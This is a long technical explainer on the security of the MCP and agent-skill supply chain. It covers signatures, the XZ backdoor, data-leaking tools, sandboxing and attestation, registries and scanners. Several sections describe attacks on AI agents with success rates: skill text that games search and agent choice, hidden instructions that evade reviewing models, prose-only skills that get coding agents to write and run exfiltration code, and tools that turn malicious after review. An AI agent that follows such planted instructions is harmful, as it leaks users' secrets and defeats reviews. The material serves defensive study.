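Requiring signatures would also offer limited protection on its own, because anyone can create a key and the protocol would have to specify whose keys to accept. Sharif would have Trust Authorities decide this, but each host would still choose which authorities to trust.

If the protocol required signatures now, many servers would probably carry signatures that hosts had no particular reason to trust, and unsigned servers would stop working. An optional standard seems better. A company could then require signatures from the servers that handle its payroll, for example, while still allowing an unsigned weather tool. This would help only if the suppliers of the payroll servers agreed to sign, and so far none of the proposals names an outside publisher that does.

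## What does a valid signature leave unproved?

Suppose the accounts department installs release 1.3 of the invoice reader and its host reports a valid signature. That result is easy to mistake for a verdict on the tool. Before relying on the tool, the department needs five claims to be true:

1. The bytes are unaltered.
2. This key signed them.
3. This party holds the key.
4. The code does what the manifest describes.
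5. The code's behaviour is acceptable.

| Claim | What supports it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The bytes are unaltered | Comparing hashes | The bytes were harmful from the start |
| This key signed them | Verifying the signature | A thief used the key |
| This party holds the key | Getting the key from an independent source, or a certificate from a trusted authority | The party is dishonest or uses a false identity |
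| The code does what the manifest describes | Reading the source, testing the tool, and build provenance that ties the source to the package | The harmful part stayed inactive during the test |
| The behaviour is acceptable | The organisation's own rules, and limits enforced from outside the tool | The rules don't cover the harm |

Cryptography settles the first two claims almost completely. How sure the host can be about who holds the key depends on how it learned of the key. No hash or signature proves anything about a server's behaviour. Metere accepts that a server admitted with a valid signature can still misbehave within the tools it may offer.

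A tool can also match its manifest while doing things the manifest omits, because manifests rarely specify what a tool doesn't do. The description "Read a PDF invoice and return the supplier, due date and total" is still true of a tool that also sends a copy of the invoice elsewhere. It would be more useful to claim that the tool does nothing else, but no amount of testing can establish that. Even a tool that matches its description exactly can be unacceptable. The `money-radar` skill, for example, openly listed the links that earned its publisher a commission.

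People can also sign statements about a tool's behaviour. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes a format in which a verifier examines other evidence, such as scan results and code reviews, and signs a single summary so that each user doesn't have to repeat the work. But the signature proves only that the verifier reached that conclusion, so the user still has to decide whether to trust the verifier's judgement.

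### XZ: a backdoor signed by a maintainer

XZ is a widely used free compression library. Two releases from early 2024, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, contained a backdoor. According to the Tukaani project's own statement, *xz backdoor*, the release archives were "created and signed by Jia Tan", then one of the project's two maintainers.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how Tan got that position. Someone using the name sent a first, harmless patch in October 2021. During 2022, other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and urged Lasse Collin, who maintained the project as an unpaid hobby, to hand over control. By the end of the year Tan could change the code directly, and Tan first built a release in March 2023.

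In February 2024 Tan added binary files to the repository that were supposedly data for testing the decompressor but contained most of the malicious code in disguised form. The release archive contained these files and an altered build script that was not in the repository. When a Linux distribution built its package, the script extracted the hidden code and put it into the library. On several distributions the SSH server, which handles remote logins, loads this library indirectly. The backdoor let the attacker run commands on such a machine without logging in.

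A distribution that verified the archive would have correctly found the right bytes, a valid signature and the key of a maintainer whose job included signing releases. The maintainer's name, Jia Tan, had more than two years of public work behind it, but it didn't identify a person.

A valid signature does not show whether a maintainer inserted malicious code or someone else did so after breaking into the maintainer's computer. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) describes finding a backdoor because logins had become slow, with a rejected login taking 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. He had also seen errors from a memory-checking program. Freund, who stresses that he is not a security researcher, considered whether someone had broken into the maintainer's computer but thought this less likely, because the maintainer had been discussing supposed fixes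 for those errors on mailing lists.

Build provenance would have helped somewhat. An archive built by a public workflow from the repository alone would have lacked the altered script, and the hidden files did nothing without it. Tan could have committed the script to the repository, but other developers would have had a chance to see it there.

### A signed tool that leaks to a permitted destination

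Aun and colleagues built the same kind of attack into agents' tools. One of their example tools extracts text from PDF files by sending them to an online text-recognition service, as the invoice reader might. The service is allowed to receive finance documents but not personnel documents. In the signed malicious version, a hidden routine keeps a salary sheet from an earlier call. When the agent later asks for the text of an invoice, the routine adds the salary sheet to the request sent to the service.

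In the version called `pool`, the user gets the correct text, the signature is valid and the tool contacts only the service it is supposed to. Another version, `smuggle`, takes its extra data from files that the tool has permission to read but doesn't need for the call.

They tested both against MCPGuard-Dynamic, an open-source program that Meta released in May 2026. The program uses Linux kernel controls to limit which files, programs and network destinations a tool can use. The test session had six calls involving personnel, board, finance and public documents, and the researchers ran each attack three times under each of seven configurations.

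In the four configurations with the kernel controls switched on, MCPGuard-Dynamic blocked every attempt to send data directly to an unlisted machine. But `pool` and `smuggle` leaked data in every trial under all seven configurations. Aun and colleagues don't consider this a bug, because the program was designed to control where a tool may connect, not which documents go into a permitted request.

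To test whether this result depended on their handwritten attacks, the researchers had a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, write hidden routines for a note-reading tool. They kept a variant only if the tool's normal output was unchanged and a planted secret leaked when there was no defence. The 189 attempts produced 91 working variants.

| Where the variant sent the secret | Variants | Stopped by a destination allow-list |
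|---|---|---|
| A host belonging to the attacker | 71 | 71 |
| A host that the policy allowed | 20 | 0 |

The allow-list therefore stopped 78% of the variants, but that figure depends entirely on how many variants of each type the researchers had. An attacker who expects an allow-list will use a permitted destination if a suitable one exists. `postmark-mcp`'s blind copies would probably also have passed such a list, because the extra address was part of an ordinary request to send an email.

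Allow-lists still offer some protection. To benefit from `pool`, the attacker has to control the text-recognition service or be able to read what it receives, which is harder than renting a server. But a publisher that offers both the tool and the online service behind it already has that control.

Checking the code beforehand didn't reliably expose these tools either. The researchers wrote 52 malicious releases by hand, all of which had valid signatures and did their advertised jobs. After the researchers obfuscated the code, a scan flagged only one release. A trial of three calls with decoy data flagged 28, but missed releases that stayed dormant at first or reacted only to a marker in a document.

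### Germline execution

Aun and colleagues propose controlling which data reaches the code, without trying to judge the code itself. They call this germline execution, after August Weismann's theory of heredity, because nothing a running copy of the tool acquires gets back into the process that later copies start from.

The organisation first labels its documents and decides which labels each destination may receive. If document *x* has the labels *ℓ*(*x*) and destination *d* may receive the labels *c*(*d*), then *d* may see the documents

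*V*(*d*) = {*x* : *ℓ*(*x*) ⊆ *c*(*d*)}.

Suppose the agent calls a tool with an invoice, labelled "finance", and a salary sheet, labelled "hr". The tool sends the invoice to the text-recognition service and returns an annotated version to the agent. The service may see only the invoice, while the agent may see both documents.

1. When the user installs the tool, the host verifies its signature and starts it in a confined process, the germline. This process loads the tool's code but never receives any user data.
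2. When the call arrives, the host groups the recipients by what they may see. Here the service forms one group and the agent another.
3. A trusted program called the broker checks that the germline is still clean. If it finds an unexpected open channel, shared writable memory or a second thread, it refuses to run the tool.
4. The broker copies the germline and gives the copy the invoice, along with the name of the salary sheet but not its contents. The copy has no network access, so it hands its request for the service to the broker, which sends it.
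5. The broker ends that copy and makes a new one, which gets both documents. The new copy runs the same code and so produces its own request to the service. The broker compares this with the earlier request but never sends it. If the two match, the copy gets the reply that the service has already given, and otherwise it gets a meaningless placeholder.
6. The broker passes the new copy's result to the agent, labelled according to all the data that could have influenced it, and ends the copy.

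If the hidden routine tries to add the salary sheet to the request, either the copy it runs in has no salary sheet or the request is never delivered. `pool` fails because each copy starts clean and keeps no data from earlier calls. A legitimate tool that needs to keep data between calls, such as a session token, has to store it through the broker, which keeps separate storage for each set of permitted labels.

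The researchers prove that this works for any signed release. In slightly simplified notation, what destination *d* receives is

requests(*d*) = *F*(*m*, *X*[*V*(*d*)], *σ*, *τ*, *R*).

*F* is whatever the tool's author wrote. Its inputs are the public details of the call (*m*), the contents of the documents that *d* may see (*X*[*V*(*d*)]), the stored data for that set of labels (*σ*), a fixed clock and random seed (*τ*), and the permitted replies (*R*). The salary sheet is not among the inputs for the text-recognition service, so changing the sheet can't change what the service receives.

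The grouping in step 2 uses every destination that the tool's manifest declares, even if the tool doesn't contact all of them. Making a copy for a destination only once the tool tries to contact it could leak one bit of the salary sheet per call, because a copy that had seen the sheet would determine whether the service got any request at all. When copies were made this way, which uses fewer resources, a test tool leaked all 64 bits of a secret in 64 calls.

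The main experiment used 51 attacks, with three trials of each.

| Defence | Runs with a detected leak, out of 153 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and pinned key | 114 | 74.5% |
| The same, with labels on tool results | 108 | 70.6% |
| Labels and a limit on files and destinations | 51 | 33.3% |
| Labels, limits and a fresh process for each call | 15 | 9.8% |
| Germline execution with one copy that holds all the data | 9 | 5.9% |
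| Germline execution | 0 | 0% |

In six of the 114 runs, the agent itself forwarded the data and the tool leaked nothing. Labels on tool results helped so little because systems that assign them usually consider only the current call. For example, Aun and colleagues tested CaMeL, a research system that tracks where an agent's data may go. In their test, a tool stored the text of a private email and returned it during a later, harmless call. CaMeL labelled the result public and let the agent send it to an untrusted recipient, but only because the test had declared the tool free of side effects.

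The finding of zero leaks in 153 runs is limited evidence because the runs covered only 51 different attacks, the researchers wrote those attacks themselves, and they counted a leak only when they found a planted string in what a destination received. The proof is better evidence, and the runs mainly test whether the software meets the proof's assumptions.

A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, 2 to 28 times faster than restarting the tool for each call. Copies run one after another, so the time grows with their number. A call with three copies took 97 milliseconds, almost as long as the 103 for a restart. In the test session, 31 of 33 ordinary calls needed only one copy. Four official MCP servers also ran without code changes on a smaller machine, where the median time per call rose from 1–18 milliseconds to 39–110. This delay would seldom matter to an agent that takes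 seconds to complete a task.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The kernel, the broker, the signature check and the organisation's labels are all correct.
- Each copy is fully confined, and the germline contains no user data.
- The tool's arguments and the names of documents contain no secrets.
- The broker treats every reply from a destination as if it held the most sensitive data that the destination may receive.
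- Nobody leaks data through the timing of requests, which the proof doesn't cover.

The labels will probably cause the most trouble in practice. If a company marks both invoices and salary sheets as "confidential", the tool may mix them freely. The text-recognition service also still receives the invoice, and nothing limits how the service uses it. Germline execution also doesn't check whether an action is acceptable. It would allow a request to delete every invoice, because the request contains no secret.

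### What is a remote server running?

The broker can't copy a program that runs on somebody else's machine, so for remote tools, Aun and colleagues' system can only label each reply as if it contained the most sensitive data the server was ever allowed to receive. In a small test, this stopped a leak of two planted secrets, but it also blocked all three public posts an honest tool tried to make. Labels based on the current call alone blocked only one.

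Signatures are less informative here too, because neither a signed manifest nor build provenance depends on the program that is running now.

Hardware attestation is meant to supply the missing link. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory neither the operating system nor the machine's operator is supposed to be able to read or change. Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, compares it to a sealed room inside the chip. A typical check has four steps:

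1. The processor computes a hash of the program as it loads it into the protected area.
2. The user's side sends a fresh random number, so that an old answer won't do.
3. The processor signs the hash and the random number with a key that the chip maker vouches for.
4. The user's side verifies the signature and compares the hash with the expected one.

If the expected hash comes from a build with provenance, the user can in principle trace the tool from its source code to the machine that handles the invoice.

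Attestation has much the same limit as signing, because it identifies the code but doesn't show whether the code is safe. *Kettle* (2026) applies attestation to builds and sums up the result as "Attestation proves identity, not intent", because if the source contains a backdoor, the attested build will contain it too. A remote server with `pool` inside would pass the check above if `pool` was part of the release the user expected.

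The user also has to trust the chip maker and the processor's firmware. Siddique cites an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted attestation keys from fully updated AMD and Intel systems using a device that cost less than $1,000 and was placed on the memory connection. Someone with such a key could sign false statements about what a machine is running. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which rules out most intruders but not a supplier that runs its server on its own hardware, and that supplier is often the party the user wants to check.

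The software for MCP is at an early stage. Siddique describes cMCP, an open-source gateway that runs in a protected area, checks each tool call against a written policy and produces a signed record of the decisions. An outsider can confirm from the record which policy applied and which tools the agent called. The record doesn't yet cover the tool server, so an outsider can't tell which code handled a call.

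### Leases for single calls

A server can pass an attestation check when the host connects and be running different code by the time of the call. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to update one support ticket. After the agent has logged in, the provider might restore an old, vulnerable version of the server or route the request through an undeclared intermediary, and the agent's login would still be valid.

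Their remedy is a capability lease, a short-lived permission for one call that is valid only while the expected program is running.

1. The host describes the call, including the tool, the object it may change, the permitted arguments and any other services that may take part.
2. A verifier examines attestation evidence from the running server and signs a result that soon expires.
3. A lease issuer combines that result with the user's login permission and the description of the call. The lease also names the host's key, so a thief can't use a copied lease from another machine.
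4. A gate in front of the server checks the login, the lease, the host's key, the age of the attestation result and the limits on the call. Only then does it let the call through, and it marks a single-use lease as spent.

The rule that the gate enforces is

call allowed ⇒ login valid ∧ expected program recently checked ∧ call within its limits.

Low-risk calls, such as reading public data, can skip the lease if both sides agree.

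Ding and colleagues tested the complete system and versions with parts removed on 190 simulated attacks. The complete system blocked them all. Without the attestation step and the check that the lease matches the running program, 30 attacks succeeded, all involving a compromised or substituted server. Without the check of the host's key, the system accepted 20 stolen or transferred credentials.

Another experiment, with four ordinary agent tasks and six types of misuse, is weaker evidence for attestation. The complete system again blocked every attack, but rules about tools, arguments and the order of calls blocked five of the six types without attestation. Most of those attacks misused a permission rather than replacing the server.

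The maximum allowed age of the check matters a great deal. In the researchers' simulations, attackers changed the server between the attestation and the call.

| Maximum age of the attestation result | Late changes blocked |
|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 100% |
| 500 milliseconds | 60% |
| 5 seconds | 0% |

The percentages depend on the delays that the researchers chose, but they show that a result only a few seconds old can be worthless. A very short limit, however, could make the gate reject legitimate calls, because a lease sent over the internet may well take longer than 50 milliseconds to arrive.

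In the agent tests, the complete system raised the 95th-percentile response time for ordinary calls from 12.2 to 15.3 milliseconds. Everything ran locally with simulated attestation and cached results, so this is weak evidence of how much delay the system would add on real hardware. The researchers did check signed evidence from a software-emulated security chip, but not a complete chain from hardware to tool.

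The design also requires every request to the server to pass through the gate. The provider controls the gate and decides which versions of its program are acceptable. Leases would therefore protect a user well against an intruder who replaces the provider's program, but much less against a dishonest provider. Like any form of attestation, they would not stop a harmful release that everyone has approved.

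### Why sign at all?

Signing is still useful despite these limits. In *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, Kalu and Davis (2025) argue that a signature stays with a package after it leaves the registry, where the registry's own protections no longer apply. Many packages reach users through mirrors, company caches or a disk carried to an isolated network. Kalu and Davis agree that signatures can be redundant for someone who downloads directly from a registry that protects its publishers' accounts and publishes hashes.

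Registries can fail too. Kalu and Davis point to RubyGems, the Ruby package registry, which attackers broke into in 2013. In 2016, a bug there could have let someone replace certain packages. MCP users have particular reason to worry about how entries reach them, because other catalogues are expected to copy and edit the official registry's entries.

The strongest practical argument for signatures is that they block substitution. Someone who breaks into a mirror or download site can't produce a valid signature for altered code. Signatures can also help with provider misbinding. Anbiaee and colleagues conclude that clients should address this by tying each tool to the provider authorised to offer it. A signature that covers both the tool and the server's address makes this possible, if the host already knows the provider's key. The check needs no human judgement, so a host can perform it every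 time an agent fetches a tool.

Signatures also make publishers accountable to some extent. After the XZ attack, Collin could state that he had created every archive with his signature and that Tan had signed the archives Tan created. Users then knew which releases came from the attacker. They didn't learn who Tan was, so nobody could use the signature to sue or arrest Tan. A company that signs under its registered name has more to lose.

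Germline execution adds to this accountability. When the two copies' requests differ, the broker can run the tool again with only the forbidden document changed. If the request changes with it, and the tool is otherwise predictable, the record proves that this exact release sends data where it shouldn't. Anyone with the release and the documents can repeat the test, and the publisher can't easily deny a release that it signed. (When a call needs only one copy, there is nothing to compare, so the system prevents the leak without producing such evidence.)

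Finally, users can revoke their trust in a key. *Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026) gives the example of CCleaner, a PC cleanup program. Attackers distributed a malicious version with a valid signature, and the certificate was revoked after this was discovered. Blocking the hash of a bad release stops only that release, whereas revoking the key also stops other releases signed with it, including those nobody has examined yet. Revocation comes too late for anyone who has already run the malicious version, and it works only on hosts that check for revoked keys.

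Signing also makes an attack harder. The XZ attacker contributed to the project for about 17 months before building and signing a first release. If nobody had checked signatures, a stolen password for the download site might have been enough. The TanStack attackers, however, got valid signatures by hijacking a build, without first earning anyone's trust, so how much harder signing makes an attack depends on how well the publisher protects whatever does the signing.

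## What do registries, scanners and reviewers catch?

A signature doesn't show whether a tool's behaviour is acceptable, so someone has to judge that separately. The official MCP Registry checks who controls a server's name but mostly leaves checking the code to others. Scanners catch many crude attacks but also flag many harmless tools, and researchers who wrote harmful skills to evade them often succeeded.

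### How the official registry checks a name

Suppose the invoice reader's developer has the GitHub account `alice` and owns the domain example.com. Model Context Protocol lets her publish the server under either, and the start of the server's name depends on whether she proves control of the account or the domain.

| Proof | What the developer does | Resulting name |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub account | Logs in to GitHub | `io.github.alice/invoice-reader` |
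| Domain record | Adds a public key to the domain's DNS records and logs in with the private key | `com.example/invoice-reader` |
| Web file | Puts the public key in a file at a fixed address on the domain and logs in with the private key | `com.example/invoice-reader` |

Only an organisation's owners can publish under its GitHub name. Previously, any member could have published a new server under that name or overwritten an existing server.

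A domain's records can hold several keys, and the registry tries all of them at login. A stolen old key therefore keeps working until the domain's owner deletes its record.

The registry also checks the link between an entry and its package. The blogger Joshua Berkowitz explains that the package must contain the server's registered name, in an npm package field, a line of the PyPI description or a Docker image label. This keeps a stranger from claiming somebody else's package.

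None of these checks would have stopped `postmark-mcp`, because its developer controlled the package and could have registered it truthfully under their own GitHub name. Only users who looked at the part of the name before the slash and knew what to expect would then have seen that the server didn't come from Postmark's domain. Many developers evidently don't look closely. UpGuard describes an analysis of 18,000 Claude Code configuration files on public GitHub pages, which found that developers were already installing servers with mistyped or near-identical names.

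### What the registry removes

Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* says the registry will remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but will keep buggy servers, duplicates of other servers and servers with security vulnerabilities. The roughly 7.6% of servers that Kraishan's census found to have a serious weakness can therefore stay. Users of the data "should assume minimal-to-no moderation", because the project has few people to do it.

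Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service* forbid publishers to list a server in a way that falsely implies a connection with another company, but the project's moderation policy doesn't include impersonation among its grounds for removal. An impostor whose code is still harmless, as `postmark-mcp`'s was for its first two days, might stay listed until somebody complained.

When the maintainers remove a server, they normally mark its entry as deleted but leave the data available. Each marketplace that copied the entry then has to notice the mark and act on it. Model Context Protocol suggests that marketplaces fetch updates about once an hour, so a malicious server could stay listed elsewhere for at least that long. Removal doesn't affect copies that people have already installed. Publishers can't withdraw a server themselves or edit a published version's data, according to Model Context Protocol's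 *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The MCP Registry leaves security scanning to package registries, such as npm, and to the marketplaces that copy its entries. The working group decided this before launch, and Socket, which sells supply-chain security, reported at the time that comprehensive security assurances were out of scope. The choice is reasonable for local servers, because the package registries have the code and the MCP Registry doesn't. But a remote server has no package to scan, so only the marketplaces are left to examine it.

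### Catalogues that choose their servers

GitHub runs a separate catalogue, the GitHub MCP Registry. GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* tells developers to publish in the official registry first and then email GitHub to ask for inclusion. To publish in the official registry, developers only have to prove that they control a name.

Anthropic reviews submissions to its directories for safety, security and compatibility. It continues to review software after listing it and may require developers to fix problems to stay listed. Docker's catalogue ties servers to a particular source commit, so reviewers at least have fixed source code to read.

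Because Anthropic's directory is selective, it holds only a small fraction of the servers in the official registry. A small company's invoice reader may be considered only after a long wait, or never.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that nine of eleven MCP registries accepted a malicious "trial balloon" in OX's test. SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* describes the submission as a proof of concept. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* adds that the nine registries accepted it without any review and that only GitHub's registry blocked it. OX doesn't explain what happened at the eleventh registry.

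OX's articles also don't name the nine, describe the entry or explain how the researchers chose the marketplaces. Acceptance means that the entry appeared in a catalogue, not that anyone installed it. A catalogue that lists everything by policy would be expected to accept it. The result is still good evidence that a listing in a typical marketplace is a poor indicator of a server's safety. It is weaker evidence that GitHub's review works, since one refusal could have had many causes.

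### How scanners look for harm

*Cloak and Detonate* (2026) surveys nine scanners for agent skills and sorts them into static scanners, scanners that use a language model as a judge, and hybrids of the two. Some newer systems also run the skill. Scanners for MCP servers use much the same methods.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code patterns | Searches the files for risky operations, such as running a shell command or reading credentials | Honest tools need many of the same operations |
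| Hidden-instruction detection | Searches descriptions and instructions for suspicious phrases, such as orders to override earlier rules | An attacker can choose other words |
| Model as judge | Asks a language model whether the tool's text and code fit its stated purpose | The model reads text that the attacker wrote |
| Trial run | Runs the tool in a sandbox and records what it does | The harmful behaviour may not occur during the trial |

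A pattern can be as simple as a list of forbidden words. Better scanners parse the code first, so they can distinguish a call to a dangerous function from a comment that mentions it.

*SkillsMetric* (2026), which examines the limits of static analysis, divides attacks on skills into three layers. Code-level attacks put harmful logic in a script, sometimes encrypted or hidden in an image. System-level attacks damage the machine or take it over, for example by deleting files or adding a login key. Semantic attacks can consist of a single sentence, such as an instruction to delete a project's folder because the project is outdated. That instruction doesn't look like malware, and it might be legitimate in a skill for tidying up old projects.

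ClawHub uses a model called ClawScan to review whether a skill's instructions, installation steps and requested credentials fit its purpose. An invoice skill that requests access to the company's accounting system would probably pass, while one that requests the user's login keys should not. Marketplaces usually combine several methods. ClawHub also runs static checks and sends the package to VirusTotal, which checks files for known malware.

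Any of these methods can fail because the scanner doesn't read the right files. *Cloak and Detonate* lists directories and file types that particular scanners never read. A skill's own metadata is also little help to scanners. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) examined 1,434,046 skills and found that more than 99% included a name and description, but only 20% included a version. Just 1.4% had a field for dependencies, although more than 30% depended on packages, other skills or online services.

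### How often scanners are wrong

A scanner's recall is the share of harmful skills it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless skills it wrongly flags. *SkillSentry* (2026) reports both for SkillSpector, run as a static scanner on three collections of test skills. The table also gives precision, the share of flagged skills that were harmful.

| Test collection | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
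|---|---|---|---|
| SkillTrustBench | 82.1% | 28.4% | 87.2% |
| MalSkillBench | 47.2% | 20.7% | 69.2% |
| HarmfulSkillBench | 6.0% | None, as all the skills are harmful | Not reported |

The same scanner caught four fifths of the harmful skills in one collection and almost none in another, so a vendor's advertised detection rate means very little unless you know what test set it was measured on.

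Precision is even less portable. The rates for SkillTrustBench imply that about 70% of its skills are harmful, whereas Koi found 824 malicious skills among roughly 10,700 on ClawHub in February 2026. If SkillSpector performed there as it did on SkillTrustBench, it would flag

824 × 0.821 ≈ 677 malicious skills and 9,876 × 0.284 ≈ 2,800 harmless ones.

It would also miss 147. Four out of five warnings would be false, compared with about one in eight on the benchmark. Someone would have to examine nearly 3,500 skills by hand or ignore most of the warnings. Kraishan's census had a similar problem with MCP servers, where manual checks confirmed only 56% of a sample of the scanner's findings.

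Trial runs can reduce the number of false alarms. *SkillSentry* is itself a system that tests skills by running them, in an artificial environment with bait for malicious code. Its developers disguised harmful skills in four ways that changed the text or code without changing the effect. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

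SkillSentry averaged 92.95%, while the best competing scanner for each disguise averaged 80.07%. The average false-alarm rate fell from 31.73% to 8.18%. The explanation is plausible, because a disguised skill must eventually do the same harm, and a trial run records what the skill does, however its code looks. But the developers tested their own system, and at that rate, scanning ClawHub as it was in February would still produce about 800 false alarms.

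### Attacks that change only a skill's text

A skill's main file, `SKILL.md`, contains its name, description and instructions. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) tested what an attacker could achieve by editing this file alone. The study started with 100 popular ClawHub skills for email, travel, tax, health and prompts, and examined which skills a search displays, which one the agent selects and which ones the registry blocks.

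For the first decision, the researchers added a short text to each skill that made it appear more relevant to a search. With OpenAI's search model, the edited skill scored higher than the original in 86% of cases, and 80% of the edited skills reached the top ten. Each skill competed with only about 20 others, so chance alone would have put nearly half in the top ten. The share that reached the top three, 56%, is better evidence, because chance would give about 15%. When the researchers had prepared the text by trial and error on a different search model, the results were about what chance would produce.

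ClawHub's real ranking also takes popularity into account. The researchers approximated it by

score = word match + similarity of meaning + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads).

With this formula, an edited skill with an average number of downloads beat the unedited version 74% of the time. A new one with no downloads won 94% of comparisons at launch but only 40% an hour later, as competing skills gained downloads. The paper recommends using search methods that are harder to manipulate and explaining each skill's ranking.

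In the second test, an agent chose between two skills that did the same thing. One skill's description had an extra sentence that exaggerated its abilities, urged the agent to use it, or claimed that it was trustworthy or well maintained. On average, four models chose the embellished version in 77.6% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. The researchers didn't test a neutral extra sentence, so some of the effect may come from the description being longer. They recommend that agents choose skills based on evidence, such as a skill's record or an independent audit, rather than on what the publisher writes.

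For the third test, Saha and colleagues built a local copy of ClawHub's own review system, with static checks, a reviewing model and VirusTotal. They took 47 skills that passed every check and made two harmful versions of each, adding a different harmful instruction to each version. The system flagged all 94 versions, but it labelled only 68.2% "malicious" and the rest "suspicious". Under a policy like ClawHub's, suspicious skills stay available with a warning, so nearly a third of the harmful versions would have remained available, even though the researchers had not yet tried to disguise them.

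They then disguised the instructions in four ways, each of which exploited a different weakness in the review.

| Weakness in the review | Harmful skills not blocked | Suggested defence |
|---|---|---|
| None, instruction added openly | 31.8% | Stricter treatment of suspicious skills |
| The reviewing model may obey text in the file | 36.5% | Least privilege when the skill runs, in case the review fails |
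| The review takes ordinary procedural text at face value | 66.3% | Closer analysis of such sections |
| The review relies on alarming words | 73.9% | Stricter treatment of suspicious skills |
| The reviewing model doesn't read the whole file | 100% | Review of every part of the file |

The paper summarises the four as a range from 36.5% to 100%, but the low end is less than five points above the undisguised result. Direct attempts to influence the reviewing model had fairly little effect. The 100% comes from a much more ordinary problem with long files, which a registry can fix by splitting them and reviewing each piece, at some extra cost.

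Blocking suspicious skills too would have stopped all of the undisguised attacks, but only about 13% of those that relied on incomplete reading, because the system labelled 87.1% of them clean. A strict registry might also have had to block a large part of its most downloaded software, since only 47 of the original 100 skills were both in English and clean in all three scans.

The researchers tested the three decisions separately. *MetaCascade* (2026), a later paper on the same kind of attack, points out that this doesn't measure a complete attack, in which the same skill has to pass review, appear in search results and then be chosen by the agent. Multiplying the three success rates wouldn't reliably estimate how often a complete attack succeeds, since text that helps with one step may hurt with another.

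### Harmful skills without harmful code

An attacker doesn't necessarily have to supply harmful code. *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies skills that contain only ordinary prose. When a coding agent follows the instructions in one, it writes and runs the harmful code itself. The paper calls this attack Semantic Compliance Hijacking.

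They tested 12 such skills with 50 harmless tasks each, using OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex with three models. Averaged over the three agents, the complete set of targeted secrets reached the attacker's server in 36% to 62% of the relevant trials, depending on the model. Attempts to make the agent run a program from the attacker's server succeeded 26% to 64% of the time. The choice of agent also mattered a lot. With the model GLM-5, for example, the attacker's program ran in 52% of trials on OpenClaw but only 2.7% on Claude Code.

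Two scanners checked the skills beforehand. SkillScan looks for suspicious code and phrases, and LLM Guard uses small classifiers to detect things like passwords, code and attempts to manipulate a model.

| Type of skill | Caught by SkillScan | Caught by LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful code in a separate script | 62.00% | 96.00% |
| Harmful code in the documentation | 91.61% | 99.81% |
| Harmful instructions without code | 0% | 0% |

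The zero rests on only 12 skills. By the Wilson formula, a scanner that catches none of 12 could still have a true detection rate of up to 24%. Neither test used a capable language model to judge what the skill would make an agent do. *MetaCascade* describes SkillScan as combining static analysis with a language model, while Liu and colleagues describe only its static rules, so the result may not apply to the complete program. The comparison also leaves out harmless skills. If LLM Guard flags most documentation that contains any code, its 99.81% is less impressive.

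As a defence, the paper proposes that developers declare which network addresses and files a skill may use. A second, isolated model would then read the skill's instructions, work out what they would lead an agent to do and block the skill if that went beyond the declaration. If an invoice skill declared access to one folder and no network, for example, an instruction to report settings to a remote office would stand out, even if the attacker phrased it politely.

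Liu and colleagues didn't test this defence. Saha and colleagues' results suggest that a reviewing model would help but could still misread well-disguised text. The declaration seems more dependable than the review, provided something outside the agent enforces it, because a sandbox without network access would stop the leak even if every reviewer misunderstood the instructions.

### What a person approves

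Approval prompts are meant to catch what earlier checks miss, but the person answering them usually has less information than the model. An official registry entry has room for only a very short description, and the tool definitions arrive after the host connects. Similarly, an agent first loads only a skill's name and description. Someone who approves the skill from its listing has read only a couple of sentences and may not have seen the several pages of instructions the model later follows.

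Hosts can also leave out the detail that matters, as Cursor's dialog did with the stolen key in Invariant Labs' first experiment. In OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, the code editor Windsurf proposed a change to its own list of MCP servers without showing the user what would change, and then made it. GitHub's Copilot displayed an explicit warning in OX's tests, so what users see depends partly on the host's design.

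A dialog that showed the full tool call would help a careful reader, but it wouldn't reveal what led the model to propose it. In Invariant Labs' second experiment, such a dialog could have exposed the wrong email address. But it would normally name only the email server, so the user would have no reason to suspect the `add` tool.

Liu and colleagues suggest giving people a plain-language summary of what a skill would do, which would be far easier to read than the skill itself. But a model has to write the summary, so if disguised text fools the model, the person will read a reassuring description and approve the skill.

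### Behaviour that begins after the review

A tool that behaves well until it has passed the review defeats a trial run, whether a person or a program conducts it. The Deadbugz server, for example, waited for a client's third call before it changed its responses. Testing longer helps only if the harm occurs at random. If a tool misbehaves in a fraction *p* of calls, the chance of seeing it at least once in *k* test calls is

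1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* at 1%, twenty calls would reveal the problem 18% of the time, and a reviewer would need 299 calls for a 95% chance of finding it. An attacker can also make the code wait for a date, a particular company's name or a real customer's invoice, and then no number of ordinary test calls will set it off. A system like SkillSentry can make its artificial environment a more attractive target, but it still has to create the conditions the attacker chose.

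In these cases, the harmful code is present during the review, so someone who reads it may notice the condition. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes attacks that reviewers can't catch this way, because the attacker adds the harmful code after the review. A skill can instruct the agent to download a script from a web address and run it. The reviewer sees the address and perhaps a harmless script, which the attacker later replaces.

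The same paper reports a demonstration by the company SafeDep in which a skill's Python script silently fetched new dependencies when it ran, much as Corelight's pinned servers did. A reviewer can approve such a skill before any malicious code exists. Normal-looking output can then hide the attack. Researchers at Cato Networks' threat laboratory built a supposed GIF converter that downloaded and ran ransomware while returning a harmless answer to the agent.

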